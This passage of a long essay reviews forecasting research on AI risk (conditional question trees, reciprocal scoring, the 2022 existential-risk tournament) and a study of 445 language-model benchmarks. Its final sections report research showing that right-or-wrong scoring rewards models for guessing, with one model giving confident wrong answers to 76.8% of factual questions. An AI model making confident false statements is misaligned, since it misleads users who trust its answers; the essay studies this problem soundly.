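$$P(U\mid\neg c) = \frac{0.001 - 0.005\times 0.10}{0.995} \approx 0.0005$$

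The change in belief is about 0.529 bits if the event happens and 0.00022 bits if it does not. The expected change is 0.005 × 0.529 + 0.995 × 0.00022, or about 0.0029 bits. The uncertainty in the original forecast was 0.0114 bits, so the question scores 25% of the maximum.

That score is very high for an event with a 1-in-200 chance because this forecaster thought about half of the total extinction risk lay in scenarios where the event happened (0.5% × 10% = 0.05%, half of 0.1%). But in 199 cases out of 200, the event would not happen, and the forecaster would only lower an already tiny estimate of the risk.

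### Interview questions and popular questions compared

Rating all 75 questions carefully would have taken too long, so eight superforecasters first made snap judgements, spending about a minute on each question. Five people who knew the worried experts well ranked the questions as they thought those experts would. The researchers used both sets of answers to draw up a shortlist.

In the main survey, the superforecasters were asked to spend about 20 minutes on each question. They eventually rated 13 from the interviews and ten popular AI questions from Metaculus and Manifold. (One had a comparable forecasting record but not the official title.) The snap judgements influenced which questions made the shortlist but did not enter the final scores. Some of the results were:

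| Question | Origin | Average percentage of maximum |
|---|---|---|
| AI unintentionally kills over a million people by 2050, and the global response does little to reduce the risk | Interviews | 6.34% |
| AI shuts many people out of assets, elections or other essentials by 2030 | Interviews | 3.55% |
| Revenue from deep learning doubles every two years before 2030 | Interviews | 1.68% |
| OpenAI announces by mid-2027 that it has solved the core problems of aligning superintelligence | Platforms | 0.28% |
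| An AI passes the Turing test set for a well-known bet before 2030 | Platforms | 0.27% |
| AI buys goods or services worth over $1 million a year by itself by 2030 | Interviews | 0.02% |
| A question about AI and movies | Platforms | 0.00% |

Nine of the 13 interview questions scored higher than all ten popular ones. Among questions resolving by 2030, the interview questions were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones (p = .025, meaning that a gap this large would be unlikely if there were no real difference). Among later questions they were eleven times as informative, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = .10). The question about movies had 1,023 traders, more than any other Manifold question in the sample, and would have earned its creator about $102 at the partner scheme's rate.

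The topics differed too. The researchers labelled all 75 interview questions and 265 AI questions from the platforms, and a question could have several labels. AI harms made up 20% of the labels in the interview set and 7% in the platform set, while AI progress and investment made up 36% of the labels in the interview set and 48% in the platform set. This comparison covers far more questions than the ratings do and suggests that the platforms gave relatively little attention to the harms that experts who worry about AI had in mind.

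### How far to trust the comparison

The average of 3.55% for the second question in the table depends heavily on one person, who scored it at 25%. The other seven people averaged about 0.5%. Even if we use their average for that question, the interview questions resolving by 2030 remain about six times as informative as the popular ones. One strong opinion also raised the top score of 6.34%. The differences between individual questions were not statistically significant, so the ranking within the table may be mostly noise.

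A bigger problem is that the two sets were filtered differently. Most of the interview questions reached the main survey because the raters or the experts' stand-ins had already judged them informative, while the platform questions were chosen for their popularity. As a check, the researchers also included two interview questions chosen at random from those that both groups had ranked in the bottom half. These scored 0.02% and 0.26%, an average of 0.14%, compared with an average of 0.12% for the ten popular questions. Two questions are too few to settle much, but the filter may explain as much of the difference between the sets as the interviews do. A fairer test would apply the same snap judgements to all 265 platform questions and compare the best from each set.

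The result also depends on whose beliefs are measured. The eight superforecasters put the probability of extinction at 0.25% on average, while 11 experts who rated some of the same questions put it at 16.8%. One of the popular questions, whether machines would match human intelligence by 2040, scored 0.14% with the superforecasters but 4.19% with the experts, who ranked it third out of 13. The experts' top question was whether the world would still have no well-aligned, highly capable AI by 2070, which scored 14.71% with them and 0.37% with the superforecasters. The experts' scores are even less certain because only four to six of them rated each question. Still, a platform that adopted the superforecasters' ranking might discard questions that could change the minds of people who are more worried.

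People may also be poor judges of what would change their minds. Many of the forecasters initially gave inconsistent probabilities, and the survey prompted them to try again. In a follow-up survey in early 2024, two of the seven participants had roughly quadrupled their estimates of extinction risk since July 2023, one from 0.1% to 0.4% and the other from 1% to 4.2%. News about AI, or the exercise itself, may have changed their minds.

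It can even be unclear whether an event would raise or lower the risk. One reader asked why experts thought extinction more than twice as likely if AI shut people out of assets or elections than if it did not, since a frightening incident might push governments to act. The Forecasting Research Institute replied that the sample was very small and that people might not expect this kind of incident to provoke a useful response. In another of its projects, a similar group thought that incidents in which AI killed many people would lower the risk, mostly for the reason the reader gave. The expert who proposed the original event had assumed an inadequate response, but the question left out that condition, which may have affected the forecasts.

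Most importantly, nobody in the study had a decision to make. An answer that raised a government's estimate from 0.1% to 0.4% would be informative, but it wouldn't change what the government did if it would act only above 1%. But learning whether a safeguard stops thieves from copying a model could decide what a company does next month while hardly affecting anyone's estimate for 2100. McCaslin and colleagues argue that informative questions are probably more useful for decisions, provided that the final outcome matters a lot to present policy. That seems reasonable for extinction, but they would need to ask policymakers to check.

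### The 2026 dispute over funding

Interviews, question writing and careful ratings are expensive, and much of the money for forecasting research comes from philanthropists associated with effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. In the 2026 essay *Forecasting is way overrated and we should stop funding it*, a forecaster who had topped Manifold's rankings for about a year estimated that these donors had spent nearly $100 million on forecasting. The author saw evidence that other causes supported by the movement had saved lives from malaria or freed hens from cages, but no similar evidence that forecasts had led to better decisions.

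The essay blames the way the field began, with supporters who had a tool they liked and went looking for problems to solve with it. Forecasting is also fun, so people can spend an evening moving a market from 57% to 53% and feel that they have improved the world's understanding of AI. Funding forecasting may have been a reasonable gamble at first, but a donor who makes risky bets has to abandon the ones that fail.

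The institute's chief executive, a co-author of the trees study, agreed with many of these concerns and admitted that the impact so far was "far from the dream", but said that the institute had informed AI companies' safety policies and advised senior American national security officials. Most of the details were confidential. The chief executive also argued that the institute should be compared with think tanks and public data projects, whose benefits are spread widely and hard to measure.

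The clearest public example concerned grants for new AI benchmarks. In an earlier tournament, the institute's forecasters had predicted that most existing benchmarks would soon saturate. The results also suggested that progress on those benchmarks would do little to settle disagreements about AI's effects. According to the chief executive, this helped to inspire the grant-maker Coefficient Giving to invite proposals for better ones. If so, forecasts did affect a decision, although the decision-maker was a funder already interested in forecasting. (Under its former name, Open Philanthropy, it had paid for the trees study.)

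Critics in the discussion pointed out that a forecast can inform a decision without improving it. One commenter suspected that the forecasters' low estimates of extinction risk had made companies' policies worse. The institute had shown its confidential evidence to its funders, but outsiders could not assess it. The organiser of a yearly survey of AI forecasts was also unsure how much good the survey had done, but commented on the essay that setting up the 2026 edition had taken only 18 hours. That seems a fair defence of a project that takes so little time, but it does not apply to one that costs millions.

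Part of the disagreement comes from treating forecasting as a single activity. The essay's best examples are trivial questions on public markets. The chief executive also thought such markets were badly suited to long-term forecasts or to estimating a policy's effects. The research the chief executive was defending pays selected people to answer selected questions. A donor could reasonably stop funding platforms but continue to fund that research, provided each project named an intended user.

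Some of the money might also be better spent on training officials. The director of the Swift Centre, who makes this complaint in *Why forecasting fails decision makers*, could not find funding for workshops that the Bank of England and a training team for British policy officials wanted. The director also asked dozens of officials about forecasting platforms' reports, and most laughed and said they had no time for them.

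### Generating questions automatically

The chief executive expected AI to make good forecasts more than a hundred times cheaper, and pointed out that AI would not get bored of answering the huge numbers of "what if" questions needed to find informative ones. AI can already write forecasting questions in bulk. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) describe a system that turned 2,500 news articles and company forecasts into 14,073 draft questions. AI reviewers checked each draft for quality, ambiguity and ease of resolution, and 1,499 questions remained after the system removed duplicates. The researchers estimate that about 96% of such questions can be resolved properly, compared with about 92% on Metaculus.

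The researchers wanted the questions to be consequential, and most concern serious subjects such as regulation, economics and international security. But a question on a serious subject can still be of little use to anyone, and the set also includes one on whether the Toronto Maple Leafs will lead their ice hockey division on New Year's Eve. The researchers list timely resolution as a primary quality and relevance to decisions as a secondary one, because relevance depends on who is deciding. This ranking is sensible for a set meant to compare AI forecasters. It also shows why automation could make the imbalance worse, since a machine can check thousands of questions for ambiguity without any information about who will use them.

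Even shorter deadlines suit systems that learn from their own forecasts. *Evolving with Open Worlds* (2026) prompts a model to generate about 50 objective questions with a 24-hour horizon. The system gets feedback almost immediately, but few policy decisions depend on what will happen within a day.

In *CruxBench*, Dai, Piao and colleagues (2026) tried to reward informative questions instead. They gave eight AI models news articles about 293 questions on Polymarket. For each question, a model had to propose a smaller one that would be settled within a 30-day window and help answer the larger one. They then compared the larger question's average market price in the 24 hours before and after the smaller one was settled. The score uses the same divergence as the trees study, but applies it to how far traders' beliefs actually moved rather than how far people predicted their own would move. Questions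 too vague to settle scored zero.

The best model scored 0.016 bits, and a baseline that picked moments at random scored 0.007. For a market that starts at 50%, these scores correspond to moves to about 57% and 55%. More capable models did better, so newer ones may well beat the baseline by more.

AI models can also be poor at identifying what their conclusions depend on. Reber, Reber and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?*, asked models to predict which factual questions their forecasts would differ on, then generated many forecasts of the same event and compared them. For a possible bankruptcy at Frontier Airlines, the model predicted that cash reserves would be crucial, but its forecasts could differ over how much weight to give a rival's recent bankruptcy. Across 15 Metaculus questions and 59 college basketball games, the predicted differences matched the real ones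 less often than random shuffling would have. The models had the same scouting reports at both stages of the basketball test, so missing information cannot explain those results.

The trees study relied on people to make a similar prediction about how their own beliefs would change. They may be better at this than these models, but nobody has yet compared the eight superforecasters' predictions with what they later came to believe. McCaslin and colleagues suggest asking their forecasters about extinction again once the 2030 questions are resolved, to see whether the answers changed their minds as much as they had expected.

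## Scoring forecasts about outcomes decades away

In 2030 those forecasters may learn how well they predicted their own changes of mind, but nobody can check their forecasts of extinction until 2100. If the forecasts are too low, there may be nobody left to check them. In their 2022 proposal for better tournaments on existential risk, Karger and colleagues describe a trade-off between rigour and relevance. Short-run questions can be settled quickly and beyond dispute, but their relevance to a long-run risk is often debatable. The questions that matter most for policy may take decades to settle, and by then it may be too late to act.

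Some forecasting questions never get an answer. A government that closes schools during a pandemic will not find out how many people would have died if it had kept them open. In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) argue that this is partly why forecasting tournaments have neglected the effects of policies.

The 2022 proposal tries to avoid the trade-off by grouping short-run questions into clusters that are informative about a long-run outcome, and by scoring forecasters on how well they predict one another's forecasts.

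### Question clusters

Karger and colleagues illustrate clusters with a scenario in which rapid progress in AI causes major upheaval in white-collar jobs by about 2040. In 2015, experts nominated three early warning signs of this upheaval. They looked for signs that were strongly correlated with the long-run outcome but only weakly with each other.

Some invented numbers show why the second condition matters. Suppose a forecaster gives the upheaval a 20% chance, and hiring of junior accountants is three times as likely to fall sharply if the upheaval is coming as it is otherwise. If hiring does fall sharply, the forecast should rise to 43%. A second sign of equal strength, perhaps from law firms, should raise it to 69% if the two signs are linked only through the upheaval. But if the second sign is just another measure of accountants' jobs, the forecast should stay at about 43%.

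The two conditions also conflict. If two signs each have a correlation of 0.9 with the outcome, their correlation with each other must be at least 2 × 0.9² − 1, or 0.62. If each has a correlation of only 0.7, they can be almost unrelated to each other. A good cluster may therefore consist of several fairly informative signs instead of a few nearly perfect ones.

Nobody can calculate these correlations for an upheaval that has not happened, so the experts rely on hunches. Karger and colleagues admit that they have no objective way to check whether the experts have chosen well, which is why they also proposed the conditional trees that the institute later built from interviews.

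### Reciprocal scoring

In reciprocal scoring, an organiser recruits forecasters with strong records, divides them at random into two teams, and asks each person to predict the other team's median forecast. Closer predictions earn larger prizes. The organiser can calculate the medians as soon as both teams have answered, and so can score even a 25-year forecast of engineered pandemics within days. The same method works for matters of judgement, such as which policy would save the most lives or which forecasting questions are worth asking.

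Forecasters rewarded for agreeing with each other may converge on a lazy answer. Karger and colleagues imagine three forecasters who must say how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and who win a prize only if they all give the same number. Each can say zero without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. If all three say zero, they all win, and none of them gains by switching to a better answer on their own.

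Now suppose Anna always works hard, and the other two know that at least one person in the group does. If they also believe that anyone who works hard will reach the same answer, and the prize is worth the effort, their best strategy is to work hard too.

The 2021 paper includes a more general model. Each forecaster does some research and gets an estimate $\theta_i$ of the true answer $\theta$. These estimates contain independent errors but are not systematically too high or too low. The forecaster then reports a number $f$ and receives a payoff of:

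$$U = -\alpha(f-\theta)^2 - \pi(f-\bar f)^2 - C(e)$$

Here $\bar f$ is the average of everyone's reports, $\alpha$ is how much the forecaster cares about being right, $\pi$ is the strength of the prize and $C(e)$ is the cost of the effort $e$. The best report is a weighted average of what the forecaster believes and what the forecaster expects others to say:

$$f = \frac{\alpha}{\alpha+\pi}\,\mathbb{E}[\theta\mid\theta_i] + \frac{\pi}{\alpha+\pi}\,\mathbb{E}[\bar f\mid\theta_i]$$

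If everyone else reports honestly, a forecaster's best guess of the others' average forecast equals their best guess of the truth, $\theta_i$. Both terms then equal $\theta_i$, so the forecaster's best reply is also to report honestly.

This works only if people care at least a little about the truth. Suppose a forecaster expects everyone else to add 40 to their honest estimates, and cares three times as much about the prize as about being right. Their best response is to add 30. But if everyone reasons this way and adds 30, the best response falls to 22.5, and so on towards zero. People who cared only about the prize would add the full 40, and nothing would bring the forecasts back down.

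Karger and colleagues suggest several safeguards:

- Organisers should use forecasters with strong records, so that nobody expects the other team to be biased and adjusts for it.
- They should watch for laziness by requiring visible contributions to team discussions and holding contests for the best-argued explanations.
- To prevent collusion, they should keep team members anonymous and score people against several teams or against randomly chosen individuals.
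- Teams should be large, because a forecaster who has found an obscure article may ignore it if the other team is unlikely to know about it. If each of 50 opponents has a 10% chance of finding the article, the chance that they all miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%.

The last calculation assumes that the opponents search independently. If the article is in a language that none of them reads, a larger team of similar people may not help.

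### Tests of the method in 2020 and 2021

In June 2021, Karger, Monrad and colleagues asked online participants to forecast ten quantities for the end of the month, including covid cases, oil prices and the weather. They randomly assigned 1,284 people to three groups. One group competed for prizes based on accuracy. Another competed to match the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters. The third had the same chance of a prize whatever they forecast.

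The researchers measured each person's errors relative to those of the third group, with lower numbers meaning greater accuracy:

| How people could win a prize | Error of the central forecast | Error across the full range of forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the outcome | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Predict the superforecasters | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Random draw | −0.34 | −0.32 |

For central forecasts, predicting the superforecasters' forecasts worked as well as predicting the outcome. When each person's high and low estimates were also included, it achieved only about two-thirds of the improvement over the random draw that predicting the outcome did, a statistically significant shortfall (p = .03).

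This is good evidence that the method makes people try harder to be accurate, but the test was easier than a forecast for 2070. The superforecasters in the study were competing to predict real outcomes less than a month away, so anyone trying to match them was aiming at forecasts that would soon be checked. When two teams predict each other's views of 2070, neither team's views can be checked against the outcome for decades.

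An earlier trial was closer to the method's intended use. In August 2020, two teams of about a dozen proven forecasters estimated how many Americans would die of covid that year, with and without each of 11 policies and two combinations of them. Asked an ordinary conditional question, a forecaster who believes that masks save lives might still predict more deaths with a mask mandate than without one, because governments are more likely to require masks when many people are dying. To prevent this, the organisers told the teams to assume that each policy began immediately and that everything else stayed the same.

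The teams ranked the policies very similarly, with a correlation of 0.83. They expected a combination of a mask mandate, free masks and a three-week stay-at-home order to save the most lives, more than 40,000 in 2020. A government could act on this ranking far more easily than on a forecast of the death toll alone.

Later research supported some of the ranking, such as the low positions of contact tracing and a ban on gatherings of more than 50 people. It gave weaker support to stay-at-home orders, which the forecasters ranked as the best single policy. However, the orders that researchers studied were often less strict than the ones the forecasters ranked.

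The forecasts of total deaths were much too low. The median forecast for 2020 was 280,000, when the true figure was just under 379,000. The median for 2021 was about 110,000, but nearly 317,000 people had died that year by the end of September. The teams' agreement about policies did not reveal these errors. Most participants seem to have been honest, since 12 of the 19 who completed an anonymous survey said they had always reported exactly what they believed, and the others said they had deviated from their beliefs only slightly.

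### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute used reciprocal scoring on a larger scale in its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. From June to October, 169 superforecasters and subject experts made forecasts about threats such as AI, pandemics and nuclear war. For questions about years after 2030, they gave their own forecasts but were scored on their predictions of what the experts and the superforecasters would say.

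The median AI expert gave AI a 3% chance of causing human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave it 0.38%. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side persuaded the other much in four months of discussion, despite rewards for sharing their best arguments. The people most worried about AI also overestimated how worried everyone else was.

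In both groups, people with higher reciprocal scores tended to give lower estimates of extinction risk. This may be a reason to trust the lower estimates, but some superforecasters may have scored well because they already knew what their friends thought. Superforecasters are a fairly small community who often discuss forecasts together, and they predicted better than the experts only when predicting other superforecasters. The two groups were about equally good at predicting experts.

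By September 2025, the outcomes of 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* found that both groups had underestimated progress in AI. These are the probabilities they had given to what actually happened on three benchmarks and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students:

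| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level performance at the Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

These results are limited evidence that the experts, who were the more worried group, are right about the risk. The experts gave each outcome two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did. If the four outcomes were independent, multiplying these ratios would favour the experts' view of AI progress by about 65 to 1. But all four measure progress in similar AI models, so they are largely redundant, and the true ratio may not be much higher than for one question alone. The results also show only which group better understood the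 pace of progress, and someone can expect AI to master mathematics quickly but still think it very unlikely to kill everyone.

Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, partly because both were too optimistic about climate technology. Accuracy did not correlate significantly with people's views on long-term risks. Individual forecasters did not beat a simple rule that assumed nothing would change, because many questions concerned unlikely events or slow trends.

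Many of the short-run questions were also poor early indicators of long-run risks. Morris, writing with the institute, points out that experts and superforecasters often agreed about the near future while disagreeing strongly about those risks. If both groups expect the same result in 2030, the result will not help show which of them is right about 2100.

### When forecasters agree on the wrong answer

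The Olympiad result shows how reciprocal scoring could penalise the more accurate of two forecasts. A superforecaster in 2022 might have privately thought that AI had a 30% chance of reaching gold level by July 2025. If the target was the other superforecasters' forecast of 2.3%, reporting 30% would produce a squared error of 0.077, while copying the target would produce none. Scored against the actual outcome, the honest forecast would have a squared error of 0.49 and the copied one 0.95.

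The tournament reduced this problem for its long-run questions by asking people for their own forecasts separately from their predictions of others' forecasts. Participants could disagree openly with the group without losing points, but they would not gain any for being right.

Karger and colleagues accept that two teams may agree because they share a misconception. They call reciprocal scores a silver standard, and would give the scores credit only where they reduce noise or bias, or help to predict events that people can check. This rule is sensible, but it helps least with the effects of policies, where the method seems most useful, because no later event will show what a rejected policy would have done.

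The covid trial and the tournament suggest that the method is modestly useful for getting people to work carefully on questions that would otherwise have no score, and for showing where careful people disagree. It is much less useful for showing that a number is right, even when two teams of similar people arrive at it.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute now also surveys a standing panel about AI. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes monthly surveys of experts, superforecasters and the public. The institute's *Wave 2* (2025) included answers from 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public. One question was how likely AI was to solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics.

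The surveys in 2026 have mixed near-term and distant questions. In June, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* covered when artificial general intelligence might arrive and how models would soon perform on a benchmark from METR, an organisation that tests AI. The benchmark measures the length of the tasks models can complete, based on how long they would take a person. The panel also answered, for a second time, a question from 2025 about AI's effect on society by 2040. Repeating a question shows how opinions are changing long before anyone can score the answers.

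The next survey, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, covers harms: a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of people, smaller incidents, losses from cybercrime and the decline of democracy in large economies. It also includes a question about when a major government will restrict the release of an AI model. The answer could help a developer plan, and news reports could probably settle it. But a government considering a restriction would also want to know how much harm it would prevent. Morris had recommended this kind of policy question after the 2022 tournament. The institute's following survey, *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, covered possible benefits.

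The panel's work also shows how easily forecasts of opinions can be confused with forecasts of events. Predicting that 20% of a panel will agree with a description of the world is different from giving that description a 20% chance of being true. After the Forecasting Research Institute published *Introducing LEAP*, a reader found an error in how its staff had presented a question that depended on people's later judgements, and the institute revised the report.

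### Taleb's objection about rare disasters

Nassim Taleb, who writes about rare and extreme events, has a more basic complaint about forecasting tournaments, which is that a yes-or-no question does not distinguish a disaster that barely meets its threshold from one that is far worse. Suppose two threats each have a 1% chance of killing at least a million people, but the first would kill two million on average and the second 200 million. The correct forecast for both questions is 1%, although the expected death tolls are 20,000 and two million.

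Taleb and Tetlock wrote about this difference together in 2013 but failed to reconcile their approaches. In 2022, Taleb and co-authors called superforecasting a "masquerade" that assessed extreme risks with sports-like tournaments when it should have used extreme value statistics.

Tetlock, Lu and Mellers reply in *False Dichotomy Alert* that the tournaments never had that purpose. IARPA wanted analysts to give better probabilities for near-term events, and chose questions whose answers had between a 10% and a 90% chance of being yes. Better near-term forecasts can still help prevent disasters by making warnings more reliable. In their rough model, a superforecaster who catches half of real threats raises false alarms in 16% of cases without a threat, compared with 31% for an ordinary forecaster. Policymakers must decide how many false alarms to accept, and they may accept a great many if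 they fear a catastrophe.

They also argue that Taleb cannot avoid using probabilities. People can tell a frightening story about almost any new technology, including genetically modified crops and the Large Hadron Collider, and governments lack the resources to guard against all of them. Anyone who chooses which threats to take seriously must be judging some more likely than others.

This is a good defence of the intelligence tournament, but a weaker defence of the institute's later work, which asks about extinction. Forecasters can answer part of the objection by giving a range of outcomes instead of a single probability. In the covid trial, the actual death toll for 2020 was close to the forecasters' 75th percentile, so they had given about a one-in-four chance to a higher toll. An official who saw the whole range would have been better prepared than one who saw only the median. Asking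 about several thresholds, such as the death of 10% of people and human extinction, gives a cruder version of the same information.

Neither approach helps if people cannot judge very small probabilities. Tetlock and colleagues concede that their methods probably help less as events become rarer, and that nobody knows at what point they stop helping. Ordinary scores are a poor measure of this ability. If an event does not happen, the Brier scores for forecasts of 0.1% and 0.001% differ by about one millionth, even though the first forecast puts the risk a hundred times higher.

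Estimates of remote risks can depend heavily on how the question is worded. In surveys of the public linked to the 2022 tournament, the median estimate of extinction risk fell from 5% to one in 15 million when the organisers asked differently. Morris describes plans to test forecasters in simulated worlds, where researchers know the true probabilities, and to ask forecasters to compare remote risks with familiar ones such as being struck by lightning.

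## A review of 445 language-model benchmarks

Benchmark designers can score a model right away because they can set questions whose answers they already know. It is harder to show that a benchmark has construct validity, meaning that a high score reflects the ability the designers wanted to measure. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks for construct validity and found weaknesses in nearly all of them.

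### How the reviewers chose and coded the papers

The researchers started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, published between 2018 and 2024. A keyword search of titles and abstracts reduced these to 2,189. An AI model, GPT-4o mini, then removed papers that did not mainly introduce a benchmark or that relied on audio or video, which left 522. Human reviewers read those and kept 445. In a check on 50 papers, the AI model kept eight of the nine that a person would have kept, so the review probably missed some relevant work. It also leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review.

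Twenty-nine expert reviewers answered a long list of questions about each paper, covering the ability it aimed to measure, the tasks, the scoring and the evidence for its claims. For 46 papers, two people did this separately. The researchers measured their agreement with a version of kappa, a statistic that allows for lucky matches:

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - 1/k}{1 - 1/k}$$

Here $P_o$ is how often the two reviewers agreed and $k$ is the number of possible answers. Random answers would give a kappa of about 0, and perfect agreement gives 1. On a yes-or-no question, two reviewers who agree 80% of the time get 0.6. The average across 30 questions was .524, which is moderate, but agreement was much lower on some of the questions that matter most here:

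| Practice | Share of benchmarks | Kappa for the question |
|---|---|---|
| Exact matching for at least part of the score | 81.3% | .512 |
| Exact matching alone | 40.7% | .512 |
| Multiple choice for at least some items | 40.0% | .707 |
| Some evidence of validity | 53.4% | .305 |
| Complete real-world tasks | Under 10% | .146 |
| Statistical tests or uncertainty estimates | 16.0% | Not reported |

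### What the reviewers found

In exact matching, a computer marks an answer correct only if it is identical to a stored answer. The 81.3% figure is probably more reliable than the 40.7% figure because of how the researchers measured agreement between reviewers. When a question allowed several answers, they counted two reviewers as agreeing if their lists overlapped by more than 30%. A reviewer who listed only exact matching therefore agreed, by this measure, with one who listed exact matching and human ratings, even though they disagreed about whether the benchmark used exact matching alone. Other scoring methods were much less common, with 17.1% of benchmarks using an AI model as a judge and 13.0% using human raters.

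The figure for real-world tasks is less certain, because pairs of reviewers chose the same description of a task's realism only 32% of the time. Writing a database query from a request in ordinary English counted as fully real. Invented tasks, such as answering questions about what the characters in a fictional conversation believe, appeared in 40.7% of benchmarks. Many benchmarks fell in between, with tasks such as exam-style science questions or real people's shopping requests on a mock website.

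Many designers also used whatever data was easy to get, which researchers call convenience sampling. The paper's results section reports that 12.3% of benchmarks relied on it entirely and another 27.0% partly, for a total of 39.3%, but its recommendations put the total at 27.0%. Convenience sampling can distort a score. For example, people take the AIME, an American mathematics competition, without calculators, so its questions use numbers that are easy to work with. A model's score on them may not predict how well it handles larger numbers.

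Few papers estimated how much of a difference between models might be luck. Suppose two models score 80% and 84% on a test of 250 questions. If we treat each model's questions as a separate random sample, the standard error of the difference is about 3.4 percentage points, so a four-point lead could easily be chance. (Comparing the models question by question can give a more precise answer.)

The papers also often gave little evidence that their benchmarks were valid. Bean and colleagues report that 31.2% of papers compared their results to a more realistic setting, but in most of these, reviewers considered the benchmark itself realistic. Only 23 papers compared benchmark results with results from a more realistic setting. A designer could do this by checking whether a medical exam score predicts how well a model supports doctors.

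Most designers do seem to have described their results fairly. Reviewers thought the claims were consistent with the paper's own definition of what it measured in 435 cases, and inconsistent in only 18. This was one of the questions they agreed on most. Problems may arise when someone else uses a score to support a broader claim.

### GSM8K, from an ability to a score

Bean and colleagues illustrate their advice with GSM8K, a popular set of grade-school mathematics problems. Its designers wanted to measure multi-step mathematical reasoning, and chose short word problems as the task and exact matching as the metric. A typical problem might ask how many rolls a baker has left after making 12 trays of eight and selling 70. Only the answer 26 earns a point.

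Each step can go wrong. The designers acknowledged that the problems test reading comprehension as well as logic, so a low score could reflect weakness in either. The problems also require arithmetic, so a model that understands the baker's problem but multiplies badly gets no credit. The designers gave their own model a calculator for this reason. Bean and colleagues would instead let every model answer with an expression such as 12 × 8 − 70 and have the scoring program calculate the result. Exact matching also gives full marks for a memorised answer. Models did significantly worse on a newly written set of similar problems, so contamination had probably raised their scores on the original set.

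Bean and colleagues still consider GSM8K generally valid as a test of grade-school mathematics, but they are more doubtful about its use as a test of logical reasoning. Few people would dispute that 26 is the right answer, so easy marking is not the main weakness here. But a school choosing an AI tutor would also want to know whether the tutor can explain a child's mistake, which final-answer scores don't measure.

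### How right-or-wrong marking rewards guessing

GSM8K gives zero to both a wrong answer and an admission of ignorance. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that this kind of scoring encourages models to hallucinate, or make confident false statements. Three of the four researchers worked at OpenAI.

Suppose a model can reliably answer 60 of 100 questions and has a 25% chance of guessing each of the others correctly. If it guesses, it will get 70 right and 30 wrong on average. If it answers "I don't know" instead, it will get 60 right and none wrong. Guessing therefore scores higher, 70 to 60, when marking counts only right answers. If marking also deducts a point for each wrong answer, guessing scores 40 and answering "I don't know" still scores 60.

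More generally, if a wrong answer costs $L$ points and saying "I don't know" scores zero, a model with a probability $p$ of being right should answer only if:

$$p - L(1-p) > 0, \quad\text{or}\quad p > \frac{L}{1+L}$$

With no penalty for wrong answers, a guess is worthwhile if it has any chance of being right. With a one-point penalty, the chance must be above 50%, and with a nine-point penalty, it must be above 90%.

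Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) looked at ten influential benchmarks in the published version of the argument, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. Only WildBench, which uses AI judges to rate responses to real users' requests, seemed to give any credit for expressing doubt. Even WildBench might score an admission of ignorance lower than a fair answer containing false statements.

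The researchers also tested two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions:

| | GPT-5-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 16.0% | 20.6% |
| Wrong | 20.8% | 76.8% |
| No answer | 63.2% | 2.6% |
| Right minus wrong | −4.8 | −56.2 |

o4-mini was slightly more accurate than GPT-5-mini but gave nearly four times as many wrong answers. When the researchers told both models that only correct answers would count and that they should guess if unsure, GPT-5-mini scored 21.8% and o4-mini 20.2%. GPT-5-mini therefore scored lower in the original test because it declined to answer some questions, not because it could answer fewer correctly.

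Kalai and colleagues propose stating the marking rule in each question. To see how this would affect developers' choices, they tested a simple way of reducing false statements. A model answered each question twice and gave no final answer if the two responses disagreed. For Google's Gemini 3 Pro, this cut wrong answers from about 28% to 9% but also cut accuracy from 71% to 61%, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. When the question stated a rule equivalent to a one-point penalty, the same method raised the model's score from 0.46 to 0.55.

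This is strong evidence that the usual scores can favour the less trustworthy model. It is weaker evidence that the scores cause hallucinations, because the researchers did not train models under different marking rules and compare them. The researchers also argue that a model's initial training produces false statements anyway, particularly about facts that appear only once in the training data. Developers also don't have to favour the higher-scoring model. OpenAI released GPT-5-mini even though it was less accurate than o4-mini on the ordinary version of SimpleQA.

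Models often fail to signal doubt. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), 75.3% of wrong answers contained no hedge. Hedged answers were wrong more often than unhedged ones (64.0% compared with 40.2%), but a user who trusted every unhedged answer would still make many mistakes.

Stating the rule also has the disadvantage of making a test less like ordinary use. Kalai and colleagues concede that people rarely tell a chatbot how sure it should be before answering. A test with an unstated rule could show whether a model can tell that a mistake about a lift's weight limit is worse than one about an acronym.

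### Why designers might prefer easy marking

One obvious reason is that expert marking is expensive. If an expert needs five minutes to mark an answer, marking 1,000 answers from each of 20 models takes about 1,667 hours, and every new model adds another 83 hours. Exact matching can score as many answers almost for free. Bean and colleagues point out that multiple-choice answers are easy to score but rarely resemble real use, while longer answers are more realistic but cost more to evaluate.

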